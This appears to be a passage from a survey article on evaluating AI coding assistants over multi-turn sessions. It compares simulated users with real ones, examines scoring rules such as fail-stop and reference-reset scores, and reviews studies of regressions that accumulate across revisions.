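| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48 | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40 | 2.17 |

Models that solved more tasks generally needed less correction, with a correlation of −0.92 between the two columns (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). However, the table has only seven models, and the correlation depends heavily on those at the ends. Removing MiniMax-2.7 weakens it to about −0.81, and also removing Opus 4.8 weakens it to about −0.63. In the middle of the table, both GLM models solved fewer tasks than GPT-5.5 but needed slightly fewer corrections. The two measures also overlap, because an assistant that gets more wrong gives the user more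 to correct. The correction count is still useful for comparing two assistants with similar success rates, since one may have required more work from the user.

The original solutions from the recordings don't score 100% either. Wu, Zhao and colleagues could extract a reference patch for 93 of the 109 tasks, and only 73 of these patches, or 78%, passed. They found three reasons:

- About 35% of the unmet goals concern how the assistant should work, such as finding the cause of a bug before editing or explaining a change to the user. A patch contains only code, so it can't meet these goals.
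- Some patches are incomplete because the original work was spread over several commits or sessions.
- A few of the original solutions were simply flawed. One fixed several parts of the program but left the main bug in place.

So an assistant could score higher than 78%, and the remaining 22% of tasks are not necessarily impossible. The gap between Opus 4.8's 63% and the reference's 78% is approximate, because the reference figure leaves out the 16 tasks without a patch.

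### How the choice of simulated user changes the score

Raghavendra and colleagues repeated SWE-Interact with a neutral simulated user, which had the same specification but no instructions to be terse, critical and slow to reveal details. With this user, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 had about half as many exchanges per session, and four of the five models scored 2.7 to 6.7 percentage points higher. On 75 tasks, that increase is only two to five tasks per model, so the persona's effect on session length is much clearer than its effect on the score.

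The choice of model to play the user can also change the ranking. When Opus 4.7 played the user, GPT 5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 25.3% to 22.7%. When GPT 5.5 played the user, Opus 4.8 won by 30.7% to 24.0%. As a user, GPT 5.5 inspected the code far more often and tended to reveal requirements one by one, which made most sessions longer. The researchers think its more complete feedback led to better final code, but only two of the five models scored higher with GPT 5.5 as the user.

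A single persona also can't represent developers in general. Wu, Luo and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks, including SWE-Interact, for simulating a user who is always clear and always right about the cause of a problem. Of 13,530 sessions from a commercial coding assistant, only 19% began with the user being both clear and right, and fewer than 1% stayed that way for five turns on the same issue. On 50 UserSWE tasks, they compared this ideal user with one whose clarity and accuracy changed from turn to turn. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards solving a task in fewer turns. GPT-6-Astra fell from 0.656 with the ideal user to 0.580 with the changing one, and Claude Opus 5 fell slightly, from 0.688 to 0.668, but Kimi K3 rose from 0.428 to 0.470.

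### Whether simulated users act like the real ones

For SWE-Together, four people compared recorded sessions of a real user with simulated sessions on the same task and tried to pick the real one. They chose the simulated session in 46% of 312 judgements (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%). Guessing would give 50%, so the simulated users were hard to tell from real ones.

This shows that the messages look authentic, perhaps as expected, since the simulated user works from the original user's own messages. It doesn't show that the original user would have sent them to a different assistant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated users' messages scored 0.71 to 0.74 for how fully they covered the original requests, so every assistant probably wasn't told some of what the real user had asked for. The narrow range means that no assistant had a much better informed user than the others.

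Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, test how simulated users respond to assistants that behave differently from the recorded one. Their own simulated user works from a model of the original user instead of a list of messages. The model covers what the user wanted, what would satisfy each wish, and what caused the user to raise or drop it. If the real user objected to a commit because it came too early, the simulated user should object only if the new assistant also commits too early.

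The researchers replayed 89 recorded sessions with two versions of the same assistant. They told a careful version to avoid the actions that the real user had objected to, and a careless version to repeat them. They scored each replay with this formula:

score = share of goals met × (real user's follow-ups + 1) / (simulated user's follow-ups + 1)

If an assistant meets 80% of the goals and the simulated user sends seven follow-ups where the real user sent five, the score is 80% × 6/8, or 60%. With a faithful simulated user, the careful assistant should usually win because it gives the user less to complain about. A win rate near 50% means the replays don't distinguish the two versions.

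The next table gives these win rates for four simulated users, all running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The other columns give the percentage of replays in which each kind of error occurred at least once. The goal-prompted user has a list of goals but no persona.

| Simulated user | Careful assistant's win rate (%) | Asked for something too early | Asked for work the real user never wanted | Stayed passive where the real user stepped in | Left out a request that still applied |
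|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | 55.1 | 77.5 | 64.0 | 1.7 | 18.5 |
| SWE-Interact | 50.6 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 3.4 | 23.6 |
| SWE-Together | 55.6 | 12.9 | 44.9 | 96.1 | 35.4 |
| SWE-WhatIf | 66.3 | 33.1 | 52.2 | 5.6 | 21.3 |

Only SWE-WhatIf's win rate was clearly above chance. The error columns suggest why the other tests' win rates were not. SWE-Interact's simulated user often asked for extra work, such as another review or another run of the checks, whichever version of the assistant it faced. SWE-Together's simulated user had no suitable message when an assistant left the recorded path, so it mostly let the work continue. This casts some doubt on SWE-Together's correction count, since an assistant that makes a new kind of mistake may get a low count because the simulated user doesn't object.

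These results come from the developers of one of the four simulators, and a language model assigned the error labels. SWE-Interact's simulated user was also run outside its own benchmark, with goals taken from recordings instead of a written specification. Even so, the best simulator asked for unwanted work in about half of its replays.

Kim and colleagues also asked 16 developers to judge simulated versions of themselves, built from their own recorded sessions. The developers said that 49% of the replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. Five found their simulated selves too formal or wordy, and three found them too insistent. Asking people to judge imitations of themselves is a stronger check than asking strangers to spot the real user, but each replay lasted no more than three turns.

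How assistants rank may depend on the kind of user. In SWE-WhatIf's replays of 58 tasks, GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five models on the 35 tasks where the user's wishes did not depend on events during the session. On the other 23 tasks, where some wishes arose only in response to events such as a failing test, it ranked fourth and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first. Each model ran each task only once, so these rankings are tentative. SWE-WhatIf also reports that its overall ranking agrees better than SWE-Together's with a ranking based on real users' sessions. With only five models, though, that difference amounts to the order of about one pair of models.

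### Evidence from customer service

Two studies compare simulated users with real people on a larger scale, but both use τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant handles customer-service requests. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people work through 165 tasks with an assistant that they also tested with 31 simulated users. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

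The simulated customers tended to give more details up front, while people gave them gradually. They were also more polite and less likely to push back. GPT-4o used polite language in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% of people's. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulated user run by GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits moved closer to human behaviour, but its overall similarity score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

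Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the assistant and changed only the model that played the customer. The assistant's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. On the hardest tasks, where the assistant had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with participants in the United States. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with these participants. The first gap may be overstated, because the assistant probably failed some of the hardest tasks through bad luck and would have done better on any second try.

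Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues attributed 49% of the failures with simulated users to the assistant alone, compared with 24% of the failures with people. People caused the failure themselves more often than simulated users did, for instance by misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. An evaluation with simulated users may therefore reveal many execution errors but miss an assistant's inability to handle a confused user.

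Neither study shows that coding benchmarks have the same bias, and Zhou and colleagues say their findings may not apply to coding. SWE-Interact's simulated user is deliberately terse and demanding, which should offset some of simulated users' usual helpfulness. But Raghavendra and colleagues did not have developers play the user on the same tasks, so it is unknown whether Opus 4.8 would score higher or lower than 26.7% with real people.

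### Why SWE-Interact found a drop and prompt splitting did not

Both SWE-Interact and the JetBrains test described in the previous section spread a complete specification over several messages. The best models in SWE-Interact succeeded about half as often under this setup, while Slinko and colleagues found no stable change in the JetBrains test. The tests differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

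The vague opening is the most obvious difference, but it doesn't explain much for the strongest models, some of which covered over 80% of the goals in their first plan. On a task about matching imported authors to existing records, GPT 5.5 was given a message of a few lines and wrote a plan that scored 96 out of 100, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's plan scored 19. Starting without the details seems to hurt weaker models more.

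Early submission can't explain the drop for the best models either. In SWE-Interact the assistant decides when to submit, and Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 generally kept going until the user had finished. Kimi K2.6, however, usually submitted after the first correction, before the user had revealed the other requirements. This can't happen in the JetBrains test, where the harness delivers all three messages before grading.

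Task selection probably explains part of the difference. Raghavendra and colleagues chose 75 tasks because they had many layers of requirements, and only a third came from SWE-bench Pro. Slinko and colleagues kept 700 of that benchmark's 731 public tasks, including many that presumably give an assistant much less to lose or forget between messages. SWE-Interact's sessions also contained more user messages, usually about seven or more compared with three, which gave the assistants more chances to forget something or introduce a bug.

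SWE-Interact relies on the simulated user to bring up each detail during the conversation, and some requirements never reached the assistant. The JetBrains script, by contrast, had to keep every requirement, and a further check looked for omissions. If 12% of Opus 4.8's failed sessions failed only because the assistant wasn't told a requirement, supplying it would recover about 9 of the 24 points that the model lost. This estimate is rough because the 12% is a share of labels across all models and some of those sessions would have failed anyway.

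When Opus 4.7 played the user, Opus 4.8 scored 22.7% with the demanding persona and 29.3% with the neutral one, compared with 50.7% when it had the written specification. GPT 5.5 scored 25.3%, 29.3% and 48.0% under the same three conditions. For both models, at least three quarters of the drop from the written specification to the demanding persona also occurred with the neutral user, who made no effort to hold anything back. In the one neutral session that the researchers reproduce, the user gives a detailed specification in the first message, makes one small correction to the plan, and approves the first version of the code without asking for changes.

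Revealing requirements gradually therefore seems to be a minor cause of the drop for these two models. More of it probably comes from replacing an exact specification with a simulated user's account of it, which can omit details that the tests still check. Extra duties, such as saving a plan and committing each revision for review, may also contribute. The two tests also used different models and harnesses, and the JetBrains researchers ran their GPT models at medium reasoning effort, while Raghavendra and colleagues used high effort. Running the same models on the same tasks, once with a full specification, once with a split script and once with a simulated user, would separate these causes.

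## Scoring a session of many turns

In the invented shop session from the first section, the code passed every test after turns 2 and 4 but not after turns 1 and 3. An evaluator who runs the tests only at the end scores this session 100%. One who runs the cumulative tests after every turn and averages the results scores it 50%. One who stops at the first failure scores it 0% and never sends the complaint about the dates.

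### Scores for a single attempt

For a session of N turns, let r_i be 1 if the code passes every required check after turn i, and 0 if it doesn't. Evaluators combine these results in several ways.

- Final-turn success = r_N.
- All-turn success = r_1 × r_2 × … × r_N, which is 1 only if no turn fails.
- Recall = 1 if r_k = 1 at any turn k up to a set limit, and 0 otherwise.
- Reciprocal rank = 1/k, where k is the first turn with r_k = 1, or 0 if there is no such turn. The average over all tasks is the mean reciprocal rank.
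- Fail-stop score = m/N, where m is the number of turns the assistant passes before its first failure.
- Reference-reset score = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N)/N, where s_i is 1 if the assistant solves turn i after the harness has replaced all earlier work with a reference solution.

Recall and mean reciprocal rank, which Han and colleagues borrowed from information retrieval, make sense when the goal stays the same and the user only asks for repairs. Suppose one assistant solves half of its tasks in the first turn and never solves the rest, while another solves every task in the third turn. The first has the higher mean reciprocal rank (0.50 against 0.33) but the lower recall (50% against 100%). ConvCodeWorld found the same trade-off among real models. Solving a task in the second turn instead of the first lowers its reciprocal rank by 0.5, while solving it in the tenth instead of the ninth lowers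 it by only about 0.01.

Neither measure suits a session in which the requirements keep growing, because the task in turn 4 is no longer the one the assistant solved in turn 3. Final-turn success works there, but it doesn't count failures the assistant later repairs. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of features that grow over several stages, reports that checking only the last stage overstates success. In its runs, 62.7% passed the first stage and 28.5% passed the whole chain.

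All these scores depend on which checks a turn has to pass. The leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* lists three solve rates for the same runs, labeled strict, iso and core. GPT 5.6 Sol solved 14.29%, 32.14% and 70.92% of the 196 turns, and GPT 6 Astra solved 16.33%, 31.63% and 69.39%. Astra leads on the strict rate and Sol on the other two, each time by four turns or fewer.

### Scores for several attempts

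A model's results vary from run to run, so evaluators often repeat a session. Pass@k, from the first section, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Its counterpart, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench introduced it, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses both measures for assistants that carry out business tasks. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability θ, pass^k is θ^k. The estimate from n attempts with c successes is

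pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

In the first section's example of three successes in ten attempts, pass@5 is about 92%, but pass^5 is 0 because there aren't five successes to choose from. Pass^k is therefore of little use for comparing models on hard tasks, where most of them would score close to zero.

The best-of-k score has the opposite bias and favours assistants whose results vary. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* ran ten models eight times on each of 280 chains of 20 requests. GPT-6 Astra's code passed every test at the end of 53.2% of its attempts, and GLM-5.3-Flash's code did so in 51.1%. Yet GLM completed 77.5% of the chains at least once in eight attempts, and Astra only 63.9%. On the chains that each model completed at least once, Astra succeeded in about 83% of its attempts and GLM in about 66%. A developer who runs an assistant once would probably prefer Astra. GLM's higher best-of-eight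 score is useful only to someone who can run eight attempts and tell which one worked.

### One task, five results

Suppose an assistant makes four attempts at a ten-turn task under fail-stop scoring, and the attempts last 3, 5, 2 and 5 turns. In a separate test that starts from reference code, the assistant solves eight of the ten turns.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference reset | 8/10 | 80% |
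| Fail-stop, best of four attempts | 5/10 | 50% |
| Fail-stop, average attempt | (3 + 5 + 2 + 5)/40 | 37.5% |
| Fail-stop, turns passed in all four attempts | 2/10 | 20% |
| Completion | no attempt passes turn 10 | 0% |

Fail-stop scores depend heavily on where the hard turns fall, so the gap between 80% and 50% can appear even if the assistant's own earlier code did no harm to its later work. If the two turns it can't solve from reference code are turns 6 and 9, an attempt is unlikely to get past turn 5, however good the earlier code is. An assistant that can solve every turn except turn 2 scores 10% under fail-stop scoring, and one that can solve every turn except turn 10 scores 90%. Both score 90% with a reference reset.

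### EvoCode-Bench

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models both ways on 26 tasks of 5 to 15 turns each, 227 turns in total. Engineers wrote the messages, tests and reference solutions, and two reviewers checked that a correct program with a different design could also pass. The assistant keeps the same workspace and conversation throughout a task. Cumulative tests run after every turn, and the next message arrives only if they all pass.

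Every task includes at least one correction to earlier behaviour and at least one conflict, in which a new requirement overturns an old one. In one 15-turn task, the assistant builds a command-line tool that processes data tables. Turn 5 replaces the tool's checksum format, turn 10 replaces the field that stores the checksum, and turn 15 changes how the tool identifies rows in a snapshot. The final tests check all three changes and the requirements from other turns that still apply.

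The main score, MT@4, gives credit for a turn if any of four attempts passes it. A fail-stop attempt ends at its first failed turn, so MT@4 equals the score of the attempt that lasted longest. Completion is the share of tasks that at least one of the four attempts finished. The reference-reset score uses one attempt per turn.

| Model | Reference reset (%) | Fail-stop, best of four (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
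|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 54.0 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 52.4 | 38.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 44.0 | 34.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9 | 36.2 | 15.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.0 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.4 | 30.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 57.3 | 29.4 | 15.4 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7.9 | 17.3 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7 | 13.7 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 46.3 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 44.1 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
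| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 23.8 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

For every model except MiMo, the reference-reset score is higher than the fail-stop score, by 22 to 40 points. Opus 4.6 scored 78.9% when each turn started from reference code and 44.0% when it built on its own code, and it completed 34.6% of the tasks. The reference-reset score also gives more weight to tasks with more turns, because it counts every turn equally, while the fail-stop score counts every task equally.

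Shen and colleagues highlight that Opus 4.6 ranks first from reference code but third in persistent work. The evidence for this change is weak. From reference code, with a single attempt at each turn, Opus 4.6 solved 179 of the 227 turns, Opus 4.7 solved 174 and GPT-5.5 solved 169. In persistent work, Opus 4.6 completed 9 of the 26 tasks, Opus 4.7 completed 11 and GPT-5.5 completed 10.

Changes to existing requirements were harder than additions, at least early on. Over the first three turns, the best-of-four pass rate was 43.2% for additions, 31.9% for corrections and 25.0% for conflicts. The differences mostly disappeared in later turns, which only the more successful attempts reached.

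### How much of the gap comes from stopping

Shen and colleagues conclude that the accumulated state of the workspace causes much of the drop between the two scores. They point out that the unequal number of attempts can't explain the drop, since having four attempts instead of one should raise the fail-stop score. But the stopping rule lowers scores even when an assistant's earlier work does no harm.

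A calculation that is not in their paper gives an idea of the size of this effect. It assumes a task of nine turns, close to the benchmark's average of 8.7, and gives the assistant the same probability p of solving each turn, independently of every other turn and attempt. An attempt gets credit for turn i only if it has passed all the turns up to and including i, which has probability p^i. The expected score of one attempt is therefore

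(p + p² + … + p⁹) / 9

The formula for the best of four attempts replaces each p^i with 1 − (1 − p^i)^4. If p is 76.7%, Opus 4.7's reference-reset score, the average would be about 33% for one attempt and about 69% for the best of four. Opus 4.7 actually scored 54.0%.

On these assumptions, about 8 of the 23 points that Opus 4.7 lost come from the stopping rule, and the other 15 could come from accumulated damage. However, the assumptions are unrealistic. If Opus 4.7 failed at the same turns in every attempt, the best of four would also score 33%. Real attempts probably fall between these extremes, as the actual score does.

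The tasks weren't equally hard either. The 11 tasks that Opus 4.7 completed account for 42.3 of its 54.0 points, so in the other 15 its best attempts got through about a fifth of the turns on average. If the tasks had been equally hard and the turns independent, it would have completed about eight tasks and got through just over half of the turns in the rest. The overall scores can't distinguish accumulated damage from differences in difficulty.

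Under fail-stop scoring, the assistant also never has to build on a failure that the tests caught, because a new message arrives only when the code has just passed every test. Earlier turns can still cause problems through bugs that the tests missed, code that works but is awkward to extend, or a long and confusing conversation. Shen and colleagues' labels suggest that most failures were simpler. In each of three groups of models, from strongest to weakest, 87% to 90% of failures were mainly due to a requirement that the assistant had not implemented.

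Fail-stop scoring also contributes to the decline by turn, because under it the pass rate on a fixed set of tasks can only fall or stay level. A single attempt with a constant 55% chance of passing each turn would have only a 5% chance of passing all of the first five. The best-of-four pass rate, averaged over all models, falls from 46.7% at turn 1 to 21.3% at turn 5, 15.8% at turn 8 and 7.7% at turn 10, while the reference-reset rate stays between 52% and 57% from turn 3 to turn 8.

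All 26 tasks have at least five turns, so we can calculate how many of the remaining model-task pairs survived each of the first five.

| Turn | Pairs of model and task that passed (%) | Share of those that passed the previous turn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7 | – |
| 2 | 36.4 | 78 |
| 3 | 26.9 | 74 |
| 4 | 22.8 | 85 |
| 5 | 21.3 | 93 |

More than half of the pairs failed at turn 1, where there was no earlier work to damage. Of those that passed turn 4, 93% also passed turn 5. The weaker models and harder tasks have mostly dropped out by then, so the high pass rate doesn't show that later turns are easier. But together, the two figures make the falling curve poor evidence of growing damage.

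Shen and colleagues also report that 57.0% of failed turns were solvable from reference code, with the share rising from 15.0% at turn 1 to 59.0% at turn 7 and above 80% after turn 12. The assistant never attempted most of these "failed" turns. The percentage is based on 21,234 failed turns, but the experiment logged only 3,657 runs, and under fail-stop scoring a run ends at its first failure. At least 83% of the failures must be zeros that the harness assigned to turns after a run had ended, so nobody knows whether the assistant would have solved those turns on its own code. The rise with depth is unsurprising, because these automatic zeros make up more of the failures at later turns.

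Consistency also fell sharply. At turn 1, at least one of the four attempts passed for 46.7% of the pairs and all four passed for 31.4%, a ratio of 67%. By turn 5, the ratio was 20%. This ratio can fall even when the assistant is equally reliable at every turn, because all four attempts pass turn 5 only if all 20 turns succeed. With a constant 90% chance of passing each turn, the ratio would fall from 66% to about 13%. Whatever the cause, a developer who needs a long session to work the first time still faces lower odds of success.

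### Tests that continue after a failure

Tests without a stopping rule give better evidence of accumulated damage. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) arranged 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, most of them three bugs long. In one condition, the harness applied the human fixes for all the earlier bugs before the assistant started on the next. In the other, the assistant continued from its own code, whether or not its last fix had worked. Across seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the assistants fixed an average of 58.9% of the bugs when they started from code with the human fixes and 36.5% when they continued from their own. The second figure was almost the same, 36.9%, when the assistants kept the conversation from one bug to the next.

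The stopping rule can't explain this gap. The choice of tasks may exaggerate it somewhat, because Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half of the bugs from reference code.

The share of chains with every bug fixed hardly changed, at 20.0% from reference code and 17.0% on the assistants' own code. If an assistant had an independent 58.9% chance of fixing each of three bugs, it would fix all three about 20% of the time, which matches the result from reference code. With a 36.5% chance for each bug, it would fix all three about 5% of the time, much less than the actual 17.0%. Failures on the assistants' own code must therefore be concentrated in the same chains, as one would expect if a bad fix causes later ones to fail. These later failures hardly affect a score that requires success at every turn, because the chain already counts as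 failed after the first mistake.

A reference reset changes both who wrote the earlier code and whether that code works. BOBA tested these separately. It gave models the same request on top of human code and on top of a model's own code that had passed every test. It also measured success on repositories where earlier requests had failed. The table gives the percentage of next requests that each of three models solved.

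| Starting point | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human code | 96.5 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| The model's own checked code | 95.9 | 91.2 | 92.8 |
| No earlier failed requests | 96.5 | 95.8 | 93.3 |
| One earlier failed request | 93.6 | 92.2 | 88.2 |
| Two earlier failed requests | 91.9 | 86.0 | 84.4 |
| Three or more earlier failed requests | 78.1 | 61.1 | 81.0 |

Model-written code that passed its checks was almost as good a starting point as the developers' code, within 4 points for every model. Requests on broken code failed about twice as often as requests on working code. Difficult projects could explain some of that difference, since they have more failures, but the same requests also failed 9 to 19 points more often on broken code than on the developers' code.

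This supports part of Shen and colleagues' conclusion, since inherited mistakes make later work harder. It also suggests the effect is small in EvoCode-Bench, where every turn starts from code that has passed the tests. The comparison isn't exact, because BOBA uses newer models and starts a fresh conversation for each request. BOBA's results also roughly fit a constant failure rate. The rate for each request stays between 3% and 6% along the chain, and compounding it over 20 requests gives roughly the observed share of attempts with no failures, which averages 39%.

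*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop using a score that gives partial credit. Models scored over 80% on separate tasks, but the best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached only 38.03% when it built each task on its own earlier work. On tasks from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the 98 tasks come from only seven projects. Here too, the assistants carried on after failures and had to work with anything they had broken.

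### The case for fail-stop scoring, and its cost

Shen and colleagues defend fail-stop scoring on the grounds that the first failure clearly marks the point at which the code stops meeting the requirements in force. If the session continues, a later failure could be due to poor maintenance, poor repair or a hard new request, and the evaluator can't easily tell which. A broken build may fail every later test, even if the assistant handles the new requests well. Replacing the code with the reference solution after each failure would avoid this, but the assistant would then be building on work it hadn't done. They use that method only for the separate reference-reset score.

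The drawback of fail-stop scoring is that it can't measure recovery. When a developer reports that the dates are a day early, the assistant has already failed, and the developer wants to know whether it can fix the mistake. Fail-stop scoring ends the session before that message. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their score may underestimate assistants that can recover, and they recommend a separate test of recovery.

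In BOBA, the models' code passed every test at the end of 51% of attempts. This includes the 39% of attempts that had no failure along the way and another 12% in which the assistant repaired its mistakes by the last request without being told about them. When the researchers told the models only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair after each failed request, the share of attempts that ended with every test passing rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points depending on the model, but the share of attempts in which a test that had passed later failed also rose, by 3 to 9 points. Models fixed between a tenth and a third of their failures with this message, and between a quarter and a half when it also named the failing test.

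## Counting the bugs that revisions introduce

In BOBA, telling models that their code had failed led to more repairs but also to more regressions. A pass rate combines these two effects into one number. An evaluator can separate them by running the same tests before and after a revision and comparing the results test by test.

### Four outcomes for each test

Suppose a program passes 30 of 40 tests, and a revision fixes 8 tests and breaks 4.

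| | Passes after the revision | Fails after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 26 kept | 4 broken |
| Failed before | 8 fixed | 2 still failing |

The program now passes 34 tests, a net gain of 4. The repair rate is 8/10, or 80%, and the break rate is 4/30, or about 13%. A revision that fixed 4 tests and broke none would also end at 34, with a repair rate of 40% and a break rate of zero. Many developers would prefer this second revision because they would already know about all the remaining failures, whereas the first breaks features they may have checked and stopped looking at.

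The choice of denominator matters too. PAIR-Bench's preservation score is the percentage of all tests that a revision doesn't break, so the revision in the table scores 90%. If a program passed only 5 of 40 tests and a revision broke all 5, the preservation score would still be 87.5%, while the break rate would be 100%.

The count also depends on which two versions the evaluator compares. In the invented shop session, the crash on months without orders appeared in turn 3 and was gone by turn 4. Comparing each turn with the one before counts one broken test and one repair, while comparing turn 1 with turn 4 counts neither. The number of broken tests can also differ from the number of bugs, because one misspelled import can fail all 40 tests, while a bug in untested code fails none.

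### Eight revisions of small programs

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, turned 542 small Python problems into conversations of eight turns. The problems come from two standard collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and 322 of them have a reference solution of at most three lines. The requests follow the same template for every problem:

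1. Write the function.
2. Check the inputs and raise errors for invalid ones.
3. Accept numbers written as text.
4. Store results so that repeated calls are faster.
5. Add new functionality.
6. Turn the function into a class.
7. Add logging and call statistics.
8. Make the main algorithm faster.

Each later request tells the model to preserve what came before. After every turn, the harness runs the problem's original tests, and from turn 6 it rewrites the calls so that they reach the new class. The score at turn t is

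pass rate = p_t / n_t

where p_t is the number of original tests that pass at turn t and n_t is the number of original tests. A task counts as having lost working behaviour if its pass rate is lower at turn 8 than at turn 1.

| Model | Turn 1 (%) | Turn 2 (%) | Turn 3 (%) | Turn 6 (%) | Turn 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 79.9 | 75.9 | 74.9 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 78.5 | 75.8 |
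| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 84.5 | 75.4 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 77.5 | 71.3 | 24.7 | 56.8 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1 | 63.0 | 49.5 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7 | 62.8 | 49.5 | 66.5 | 57.9 |

Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost working behaviour. A task counts if it lost even one test, but not if the revisions fixed as many tests as they broke, so the true share of tasks with a broken test could be higher.

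Most of the losses came early. GPT-4o's score fell 17.8 points overall, 14.3 of them by turn 3, after the two requests that concern inputs. In Ma and colleagues' own figures, DeepSeek-R1-Distill gained 32 points between turns 3 and 6 and Qwen3 gained 17, which seems at odds with their statement that no model showed a sustained recovery. Neither model returned to its starting score, but much of what they broke at turn 3 was evidently repairable.

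The size of a typical regression also varied by model. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each regressed on just under half of the problems they had solved completely at turn 1, but ended with every test failing on 3% or less of them. Llama regressed on 82% of such problems and ended with every test failing on 34%.

All six models were old by the time the study appeared in July 2026, and they had to answer in text without running their code. A current coding agent can test its code on a few inputs before it replies, which might catch many of these breaks.

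### Conflicts and forgotten requirements

To find out why tests broke, four of the researchers independently labelled 384 failures from all turns and models. They agreed well, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Main cause | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|
| New code conflicts with earlier code or requirements | 55.7 |
| The model forgot an earlier requirement, or part of it | 21.1 |
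| The first version was already wrong | 12.5 |
| The code had grown too large or lost a necessary part | 10.7 |

About half of the conflicts were over-guarding, in which new input checks reject something the original problem allows. For example, the model might add a check that raises an error on an empty list when the function should return zero. In nearly all the other conflicts, new logic contradicted old logic and produced wrong results.

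Reminders of earlier requests prevented only a small part of the decline in pass rates, which suggests that forgetting isn't the main problem. Ma and colleagues put a summary of every earlier request at the top of each new message. DeepSeek-V3's final pass rate was 80.1% with these reminders and 75.8% without them, but the run with reminders had also started 3.6 points higher by chance. Over the conversation, its pass rate fell 11.1 points with reminders and 11.8 without. Llama's fell 40.3 points with reminders and 44.5 without.

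The exact proportions probably depend on the script. Two of the seven follow-up requests concern which inputs to accept, so there were many chances for over-guarding. The sample also comes from all failing turns, so a bug that appeared in turn 2 and stayed could be drawn at any later turn. The mix differs with other scripts. Forgotten requirements were a leading cause of failure in SWE-Interact, and regressions were a minor one in EvoCode-Bench.

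### Check, roll back and retry

Ma and colleagues' best remedy, which they call a verification gate, works as follows:

1. After each turn from the second on, the harness runs the tests.
2. If the pass rate has fallen since the previous turn, the harness rejects the new code.
3. The model gets the last version that passed, the number of tests its rejected version failed, and the same request again.
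4. The model has one more try. The harness keeps the retry if it passes at least as many tests as the rejected code, and otherwise keeps the rejected code.

Because the last step can leave broken code in place, the method reduces regressions without ruling them out.

| Model and method | Turn 1 (%) | Turn 8 (%) | Points lost | Tasks that lost behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no help | 87.6 | 75.8 | 11.8 | 43.2 |
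| DeepSeek-V3, check and retry | 91.1 | 87.9 | 3.2 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, check, retry and reminders | 90.5 | 87.0 | 3.5 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no help | 76.1 | 31.6 | 44.5 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, check and retry | 76.1 | 47.3 | 28.8 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, check, retry and reminders | 76.1 | 42.3 | 33.8 | 59.4 |

DeepSeek-V3's rise from 75.8% to 87.9% overstates the method's effect, because the run with checks also started from a higher score. The method reduced the drop from the starting score by 8.6 points. For Llama, which started from the same score in every run, it reduced the drop by 15.7 points, but Llama needed more than twice as many retries per task (2.29, against 1.08 for DeepSeek-V3).

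A larger problem is that the check uses the same tests that produce the final score. Whenever the first attempt lowers the pass rate, the harness takes the better of two attempts on those tests. Scores would therefore improve somewhat even if the second attempt differed from the first only by chance.

The tests also cover only the original function, not whether the code validates inputs, stores results or keeps statistics. A model that returned the last passing version unchanged would pass at every turn except the one that asks for a class. So the retries may have scored better partly because they did less of what the user asked, and the study has no measurement that could rule this out.

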